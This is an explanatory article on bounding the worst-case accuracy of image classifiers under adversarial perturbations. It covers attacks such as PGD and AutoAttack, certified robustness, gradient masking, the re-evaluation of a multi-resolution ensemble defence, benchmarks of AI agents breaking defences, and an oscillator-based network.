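# Measuring worst-case accuracy in models without adversarial training: attacks and certified robustness

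## Worst-case accuracy and the two ways to bound it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier that does very well on ordinary pictures can still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which a network recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern of noise computed to cause the mistake. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

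Worst-case accuracy measures this weakness, which ordinary test accuracy does not. It is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right when an adversary may alter each one in any way within a fixed limit. Researchers usually cannot compute it for a large network, so they publish one of two bounds instead. Attack accuracy, the share still classified correctly after a particular attack, is an upper bound. Certified accuracy, the share proved to stay correct under every allowed change, is a lower bound. Attack accuracy is least trustworthy as an estimate when the network was trained without adversarial examples.

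### Encoders, probes and budgets

A classifier can be split into an encoder, which computes internal features (the representation) from the input, and a simple last layer, which turns those features into a label. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, write the encoder as a map f from an input x to a representation z = f(x), from which a simpler mapping, such as a linear one, can predict the label y. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on top of a frozen encoder to test its features. An adversary succeeds by altering pixels to change the predicted label, so an encoder's worst-case accuracy is defined only for a given probe and labelled task.

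The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the adversary's change, as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by about 3% of the brightness range, and changing them all by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that change but allows a single value to change by half the brightness range. Because these budgets allow such different changes, a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget.

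Take a classifier F and n test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The worst-case accuracy at budget ε is

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The altered picture must still be a valid picture. Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, a picture that the classifier gets wrong unaltered counts as a failure. The "for all" condition is hard to check because even a small budget allows far more altered pictures than anyone could try.

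Worst-case accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows, and the curves of two models can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the ℓ2 budget in a CIFAR-10 ranking and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places. A claim that one model is more robust than another can therefore hold only for a stated budget.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

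An attack is a search for an allowed change to a picture that makes the classifier wrong. If the search succeeds, the classifier is not robust at that picture. If it fails, either the classifier is robust there or the attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Attack accuracy, the share of test pictures still classified correctly after the attack, is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Papers often report it as "robust accuracy", which blurs the difference between the bound and the worst-case accuracy itself.

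A certificate bounds the number from below. A certifier is an algorithm that takes a classifier, an input and a budget and tries to prove that no allowed change alters the prediction. Mangal and colleagues call it sound if it never issues a false proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and the certifier proves stable, and the distance out to which a proof reaches around one picture is its certified radius. For the same model, norm, budget and test pictures,

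$$A_{\text{certified}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;A_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;A_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon).$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses both the attack figure and the certified figure, and notes that the attack figure cannot fall below the certified one. If it did, the certifier or the attack code would contain a mistake.

It is easy to overlook that the attack and the certificate must apply to the same model. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input with a base classifier, the original network, and takes the majority vote. The resulting majority-vote model is called the smoothed classifier. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes the method as giving probabilistic certificates for the smoothed classifier. These certificates do not cover the base classifier, so an attack on the base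 classifier bounds a different model's worst-case accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures. After an attack, the classifier still gets 620 right, and a sound certifier proves 300 of those robust. Then the classifier fails on 380 pictures in the worst case, succeeds on 300, and the other 320 are undecided. Worst-case accuracy is therefore between 30% and 62%. The midpoint, 46%, is not a justified estimate, because there is no reason to expect the undecided cases to split evenly.

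Suppose a second classifier still classifies 500 pictures correctly under attack and has certificates for 400, so its worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 50%. The first classifier has higher attack accuracy (62% versus 50%) but lower certified accuracy (30% versus 40%), so either could have the higher worst-case accuracy. The ranking would be certain only if one classifier's certified accuracy exceeded the other's attack accuracy.

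Sometimes the interval is narrow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and had been trained to be provably robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its verified lower bound was 93.32% and its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, a difference of 64 digits in a test set of 10,000. Few networks have an interval this narrow, partly because certifiers are limited in what they can prove.

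### Sound and complete certifiers

Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. A certifier that always answers "not proved" is sound, and an attack that returns the original picture is legitimate, but the bounds they give, though valid, are useless.

A complete certifier also guarantees that an adversarial example exists for every input it fails to certify. With enough computing time, it would close the interval and give the exact worst-case accuracy. An incomplete certifier may fail to certify an input because its bounds were too loose or because it reached its stopping point. A certified accuracy of 0% from an incomplete certifier is therefore not evidence that the network is fragile.

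Complete certifiers take too much computation to use everywhere. Mangal and colleagues, citing a 2017 result by Katz and co-workers, state that complete certification of deep neural networks is NP-complete. Roughly, anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time on every instance. This limit applies to the hardest instances, and complete certifiers do work on small networks. They have difficulty scaling to modern networks, so large networks usually get incomplete certificates. Some of these are deterministic, such as those from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Others, such as those from smoothing, are probabilistic and have a small chance of being false proofs.

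A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that carries it out. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of the evaluation literature, reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### How attacks search

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes a white-box adversary, who knows the network's weights and can compute how the loss (a number that is high when the network is confidently wrong) changes with each pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the common benchmark. Its ℓ∞ form works as follows.

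1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back: clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid brightness range.
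5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and perhaps restart the whole search from other random points.

In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method is an older, weaker attack that takes a single large step. One MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' paper shows how much the search matters. It kept 95.6% accuracy against the single-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. All three figures are upper bounds on the network's unknown worst-case accuracy.

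Croce and Hein identify PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, as weaknesses. The gradient of cross-entropy approaches zero when the network gives its predicted class a probability close to 1, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a full set of attacks.

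That battery is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run with fixed settings. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on cross-entropy that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong score by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the outputs has no effect.
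- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

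AutoAttack was recommended as a minimum test, and the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close this bound is to the worst case. Their sets of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 held-out defences under ℓ2 and on 10 of 13 under ℓ∞. Talluri cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

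Models with random components need one more technique. If a network transforms its input at random before classifying it, a single gradient reflects one draw of the randomness and may point the wrong way for the next. Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

where t is a random transformation from a set T. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws several transformations, averages, and then takes a step. In the "rand" version of AutoAttack, meant for such models, each APGD step follows an average of 20 gradients. One randomised defence without adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 40.8%. Croce and Hein measured 18.2% with attacks adapted in this way.

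### Adversarial training and the loss surface

The same search can serve the defender. Mądry and colleagues train a network by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the worst allowed change to one picture. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the altered picture. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of pictures and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the resulting network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

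Scores for adversarially trained networks have held up better than most. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training method was not among the seven. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, they measured 44.04% accuracy, down from the reported 47.04%, a small drop by the standards of their survey.

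Part of the reason is the shape of the loss surface, the loss as a function of the input picture. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. If a much worse adversarial example were easy to reach, some of those searches should have found it, though Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated peaks could still exist. They also saw the clustering in networks with ordinary training, so clustering alone cannot explain why adversarial training fares better. It probably matters more that adversarial training penalises errors wherever PGD can reach around each picture. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting loss surface as typically smooth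 but not flat, which gives PGD a slope to follow.

A network trained against a gradient attack can lower its loss by becoming robust or by making the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained a network against the single-step attack with a large budget. The network overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to PGD.

A subtler case is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean picture plus β times a measure of how far the network's outputs on the clean and altered pictures diverge. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with identical settings but different random seeds. The first scored 24.41% under ten steps of PGD and 20.27%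 under AutoAttack. The second scored 28.72% under PGD but 10.42% under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD would have meant picking the worse network. They then trained ten networks per setting, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The problem appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made it more likely.

### Two ways attack scores fail without adversarial training

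The more common failure is that every model without adversarial training scores zero. In a small study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The network with ordinary training got 91.61% of clean pictures right, but under PGD it got none of 10,000 right at either ℓ∞ budget, 0.1 or 0.2. Adversarially trained versions kept 72.98% and 68.24% accuracy at the budgets they had trained for.

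If an attack reduces a model's accuracy to 0%, its worst-case accuracy is also 0%. But when two ordinary networks both score 0%, the result cannot distinguish them, however much their features differ. A researcher can shrink the perturbation budget until a difference appears, but if their accuracy curves cross, which network ranks higher depends on the budget chosen.

The other failure is a score that is too high. This can happen through gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues trace the cases they studied to operations with no usable gradient, randomness, and very deep chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Unusual architectures often contain one of these, even if their designers did not intend any masking. One example is a multi-resolution image classifier whose measured accuracy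 later fell from 62% to 11%. Another is JEM-10, a randomised, energy-based classifier that learns to model the pictures as well as their labels. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.6%. Croce and Hein found 9.92% with a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. They built theirs on JEM-0, a related version in which the randomness has little influence.

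Korshunova and colleagues trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks without any regularisation. Under 20 steps of PGD from a single start, some of them exceeded the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained network. Under a stronger mixture of attacks, the accuracy of all of them fell to zero. An evaluation using only the PGD attack would therefore have ranked a network with no robustness above an adversarially trained one.

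The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular model under test. For a step without a usable gradient, for example, Athalye and colleagues run the network forward as usual but substitute a smooth approximation of that step when they compute gradients. The trouble is knowing when an attack has become adaptive enough. They list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
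- Attacks that cannot see the gradients do better than attacks that can.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a clean result on this list does not prove a defence is sound, because the signs do not cover every case of masking. Researchers had come to treat it as proof, although Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

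Zimmermann and colleagues propose testing the attack instead. They keep the encoder and replace the last layer with a new linear one, which they train to tell slightly altered copies of a picture from copies altered by the full budget. Every copy at the edge of the budget is then an adversarial example for the new classifier. They run the defence's original attack on this classifier, and in 11 of 13 published evaluations it did not reliably find these examples. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. An attack that passes the test may still miss adversarial examples in the real model, so accuracy under that attack is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

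## An image classifier whose robustness fell from 62% to 11%

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described an image classifier that had never trained on adversarial examples and kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best entry at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack scores, had used adversarial training and scored 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the new classifier scored 48%, above the leaderboard's best of 42.67%. If these figures were close to worst-case accuracy, robust classifiers would no longer need adversarial training.

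Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, then attacked a simpler version of the classifier, which Fort had released as demonstration code. This version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 11.3% under an adaptive attack.

### Noisy copies, many layers and a vote

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from ResNet-152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed its input and retrained it briefly on CIFAR-10. They copied each picture at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), enlarged the copies to a common size and stacked them, so the network received twelve channels of pixel values instead of three. They also shifted every copy at random by up to three pixels, varied its contrast and colour slightly, and added noise. They took inspiration from the human eye, which makes tiny involuntary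 movements even when a person stares at a fixed point. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51/255, more than six times the adversary's budget. With these input changes alone, the network kept 41.44% accuracy under the "rand" version of AutoAttack.

The defence also uses linear probes on the network's intermediate layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked an ordinary final classifier, the probes on all but the last few layers lost little accuracy. An attack aimed at a probe in the early, middle or late part of the network mainly fooled probes in that part. The researchers therefore let the probes vote, expecting the ones an attack had not fooled to outvote the ones it had. This evidence was incomplete because each attack had targeted a single layer, whereas an adversary who knows about the vote will look for a change that fools many layers at once.

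A rule called CrossMax counts the votes. Simply averaging the probes' scores would let one badly fooled probe decide the outcome if its score were large enough. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their remedy from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that one extravagant bid does not set the price. Let $Z_{nc}$ be the score that predictor $n$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax computes

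$$\hat Z_{nc}=Z_{nc}-\max_{c'}Z_{nc'},\qquad \tilde Z_{nc}=\hat Z_{nc}-\max_{n'}\hat Z_{n'c},$$

and then takes, for each class, the k-th largest of the values $\tilde Z_{1c},\dots,\tilde Z_{Nc}$. The class with the highest result wins. The first subtraction sets every predictor's top score to zero, and the second sets the top value within every class to zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-largest value for probes within one network and the median for a group of equally good networks.

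Suppose one predictor gives a picture of a dog a score of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "car", and a second gives it 4 and 1. An attack has made a third give it 0 and 20. The averages are 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so averaging produces the wrong label. After the two subtractions, the values are 0, 0 and −20 for "dog" and −3, −3 and 0 for "car". The medians are 0 and −3, so the label is now "dog".

The vote among probes raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 53.12%. A second CrossMax vote, among three such networks trained separately, raised accuracy to 71.88%, or 92 of the 128 images tested.

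### Adapting the attack

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the randomness and the voting cause severe gradient masking. Because of the noise, each gradient depends partly on a single random draw. CrossMax voting uses a median or third-largest value, which depends only on the predictor at that rank. As the attack changes that predictor's score, another predictor takes its rank, and the gradient changes direction.

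Fort and Lakshminarayanan knew about this effect and counted it in the defence's favour, as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" for the attacker. But hindering gradient search does not remove any adversarial examples. They considered masking and thought it very unlikely after trying variants of the voting rule. In one such experiment, they attacked an ensemble of ten ordinary networks at a budget of 4/255. It kept 22% accuracy with the two subtractions in the order given above and 0% with the order reversed. They took this as a reason to prefer the first order, but the result is equally consistent with that order giving the attack worse gradients.

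Zhang and colleagues tested the released classifier on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each of the last three rows adds one more adaptation to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Long run of projected gradient descent | 54.0% |
| The same, with one adaptation | 32.6% |
| With two adaptations | 27.5% |
| With three adaptations | 11.3% |

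The long run of gradient descent only extended the search, yet it found failures that AutoAttack had missed. That alone was a warning, since AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack. The larger drops came from adapting the attack to the defence with standard techniques. The standard way to handle noise is expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random draws. An attacker can get past a voting rule like CrossMax by computing gradients through a smoother substitute, such as the plain average of the probes' scores. An attacker can also find adversarial examples on a simplified copy of the model and use them as starting points against the real one.

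With only 100 pictures, the standard error is about five percentage points for the AutoAttack figure of 61.8% and three for the final figure of 11.3%, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The table does not show the worst-case accuracy of the 72% model, a combination of three networks that Zhang and colleagues did not attack. There is little reason to trust its AutoAttack score, since it relies on the same noise and the same vote as the smaller model, but its worst-case accuracy could still be above 11%.

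Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a failure, because a picture that fools the classifier under one draw of the noise may be classified correctly under the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a smaller network from scratch, and its accuracy was 44.53% after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks. They reported its adversarial accuracy as 64.06%, apparently because they passed the altered pictures through the network again with fresh noise. Either convention is defensible, but two randomised models should be compared using the same one.

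### Testing the attack before trusting it

Zhang and colleagues also used two diagnostics that can indicate an attack is weak before anyone has built a stronger one.

One way to see whether the defence is hindering a gradient attack is to plot slices of the loss surface. The evaluator takes a picture, picks two directions in which to change its pixels, and plots the loss over a grid of points along those directions. If the surface slopes steadily towards high loss, a gradient attack can follow the slope. If it is jagged, the slope at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high, and the attack may stop at a small peak or wander. The evaluator can also hold the noise fixed, or replace the vote with an average, and plot the slice again to see which part of the defence makes the surface rough. A slice covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions in which a CIFAR-10 picture can vary, so a smooth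 slice does not prove that the attack will succeed.

The other diagnostic is the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which replaces the classifier's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example. The attack from the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the pictures, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Scaling the 61.8% down by that proportion would be a mistake, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

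Passing the test means more when the planted examples are harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. They then compare the attack with random guessing, given about the same number of tries. If guessing does almost as well, the pass means little. If the attack doesn't succeed reliably on any version, it has failed the test.

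In one published evaluation that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. They traced the failure to batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. The evaluation code let these layers update during the attack, so the model kept changing. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75. The new attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

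A flawed evaluation can also pass the test. In one case the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so on pictures that the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test could not detect this, because its new classifier is built to classify every unaltered picture correctly.

### Why readable changes were weak evidence

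To support their defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported attack scores and also proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model is robust if attacks on it typically make changes that people can interpret. Attacks on an ordinary classifier produce what looks like meaningless noise, but attacks on theirs split a pear into two apples and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. When they started from a plain grey square and followed the gradient towards "apple", a recognisable apple appeared. These results seem to show that the classifier relies on the same features as a person.

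The pear and the cloud came from attacks with a budget of up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget at which the 72% was measured. Even if a person can interpret the changes that cause a wrong label at a large budget, changes that look meaningless may still cause one at the smaller budget. The attacks also followed the model's gradients, so if those gradients are masked, the attacks may have missed other adversarial examples within the budget.

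Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own paper gives another reason for doubt. They produced similar readable pictures by attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers that had no defence, and also CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. They built the change to the image as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and random shifts during the search. Readability can therefore come from the way the search is set up, even when the model is fragile. Their defence builds several resolutions, noise and random shifts into the classifier itself, so every gradient attack on it passes through them.

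Fort (2025) argues in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some attacks within the 8/255 budget change what people see as well as what the model predicts, and that it is odd to count these as failures of the model. At a lecture, he showed altered pictures of a house, which the model labelled "road", and of the sea, which it labelled "mountain". Most of the audience agreed with the model when choosing from a short list of classes. If this were common, worst-case accuracy at 8/255 would partly measure the ambiguity of small, blurry pictures, but two pictures and a restricted choice of answers cannot show that it is. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks along with the unaltered originals.

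### A bug in the attacker's favour

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce this result and found that the altered pictures exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to the original. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to each round's change from the previous round's output, instead of to the total change from the original picture. The total reached about 15.8/255 by the second round and about 30.5/255 by the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, well over half the brightness range. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake, and the 11.3% comes from the corrected version of February 2025.

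An attack that exceeds the budget does not give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at that budget, so the published figure was not a valid bound until it was corrected. The correction raised the defence's score slightly and did not change the main finding.

Fort reached a more favourable conclusion, that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness. He attacked a stronger version, which combined all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. Under the best attack he had tried, with the budget properly enforced, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. In the original paper, a ResNet-152 with this kind of vote scored about 46% on the same dataset. Fort's figure is also an upper bound, so it is compatible with some robustness but doesn't prove any.

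Mistakes that overstate robustness are at least as common. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence accepted by a leading security conference. The defence's evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line brought the model's accuracy to 0%.

One of the two kinds of mistake is easier for an outsider to catch. Anyone who has the altered pictures can check a successful attack by subtracting the originals, confirming that no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255, and running the classifier. After the bug, Zhang and colleagues adopted a similar safeguard, using one script to create the altered pictures and a separate script to check them. A failed attack can't be checked this way because it leaves only pictures that the classifier still gets right.

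### The record, and the case for attacks

Many published defences have failed like this one. In 2020, two years after Athalye and colleagues published their breaks, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences by adapting the attack to each one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so researchers tend to publish breaks in batches. Talluri reports that defences using a generative model to clean the input before classifying it also failed once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

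Known techniques were enough to break Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, as they had been for most of its predecessors. Researchers who evaluate defences by attacking them can therefore argue that the method is sound and that the failures come from evaluators who did not apply the available tools thoroughly. An attack can test the exact network that someone intends to use, whatever its size or design, and a successful one yields a counterexample that anyone can verify. Where gradients are informative, as they usually are after adversarial training, scores from good attacks have changed little over the years. On this view, a careful evaluator who adapts the attack, tests it with planted examples and checks the budget should get a number close to the true worst-case accuracy.

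That argument is strong for breaking defences but weaker for measuring them, because it gives no rule for when to stop. The re-evaluation produced figures of 61.8%, 54.0%, 32.6% and 27.5% before reaching 11.3%, and an evaluator who stopped at any of these would have had a plausible result to publish. Nothing in the sequence indicates that 11.3% is the lowest figure an attack could reach. The defence does not rival adversarial training whether its robustness is 11% or 0%, but the remaining uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing two unusual models with similar robustness. Each needs its own adaptive attack, and the model whose evaluator stopped trying sooner will look more robust.

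*DIGN*, a noise-based defence from November 2026, shows how hard it is to judge a new score of this kind. It reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75.81% under a 20-step adaptive gradient attack and 75.69% under Square Attack, both close to its AutoAttack result. The paper treats this agreement between different kinds of search as support for the defence, and it is some support, especially since Square Attack does not use gradients. But AutoAttack and long gradient descent also gave fairly similar figures for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, and both were more than 40 points too high. A longer attack and a test with planted examples would be more informative than a third search that gave the same number. Popovic and colleagues similarly argue that the apparent robustness of noisy defences often comes largely from obfuscated gradients.

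### Can AI agents do the work?

Adaptive attacks are laborious mainly because an expert has to study each defence and write code to attack it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether agents built on large language models could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of defences from real research code, and added 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Each agent received the code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and had to alter the pictures within that budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on clean ones. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the real defences, broke 30% of them.

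An earlier version of the benchmark paper, from March 2025, tracked the agents' progress step by step. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It carried out a working single-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with an iterative attack. Carlini and colleagues found that the agent never identified the right fix when a defence masked its gradients. Many failures were unrelated to robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

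The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time would cost. The success rates come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating any defence.

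A designer can already use an agent to run a first adaptive attack on a new defence with little effort, and a successful attack is as conclusive as one from a human expert. Establishing a high robustness score is still laborious, because an agent's failure may mean that the defence is robust, that the agent did not detect masked gradients, or that it never got the code to run. Someone has to find out which, and checking for masked gradients means repeating much of the expert's work.

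## An oscillator network whose robustness is still uncertain

Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL) is an image classifier built from units that behave like coupled oscillators. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* and did not train it on adversarial examples. They reported 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "rand" version of AutoAttack, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is the mean of five separately trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100 they reported 50.44%.

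Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported similar figures for their multi-resolution classifier before an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a simpler version to 11%. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a re-evaluation of OPL. If OPL's score is close to its worst-case accuracy, robust models can now be trained with much less computation. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training took 3.99 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than for an adversarially trained model that scores 73.71% under standard AutoAttack.

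### Units that fall into step

A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs a single number. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced it with an oscillator, an arrow of length 1 that can turn. They took the rule for its motion from the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators synchronise, as fireflies do when they flash together. In the original model, each oscillator has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

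$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here ωᵢ is the speed at which oscillator i would turn on its own, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to oscillator j. A positive link pulls two oscillators toward the same direction, and a negative link pushes them toward opposite directions.

Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN) replace the angle with a direction xᵢ in N dimensions. The network updates all the directions in discrete steps:

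$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\|_2}.$$

The matrix Ωᵢ makes the oscillator rotate on its own, cᵢ is a pull computed from the picture, and the sum is the pull of the other oscillators. The projection Proj removes the part of the combined pull that lies along the arrow, leaving the part that turns it. The number γ sets the step size, and the division restores the arrow to length 1. After a few steps, the network computes features from the lengths of weighted sums of arrows, so turning all the arrows together does not change the features.

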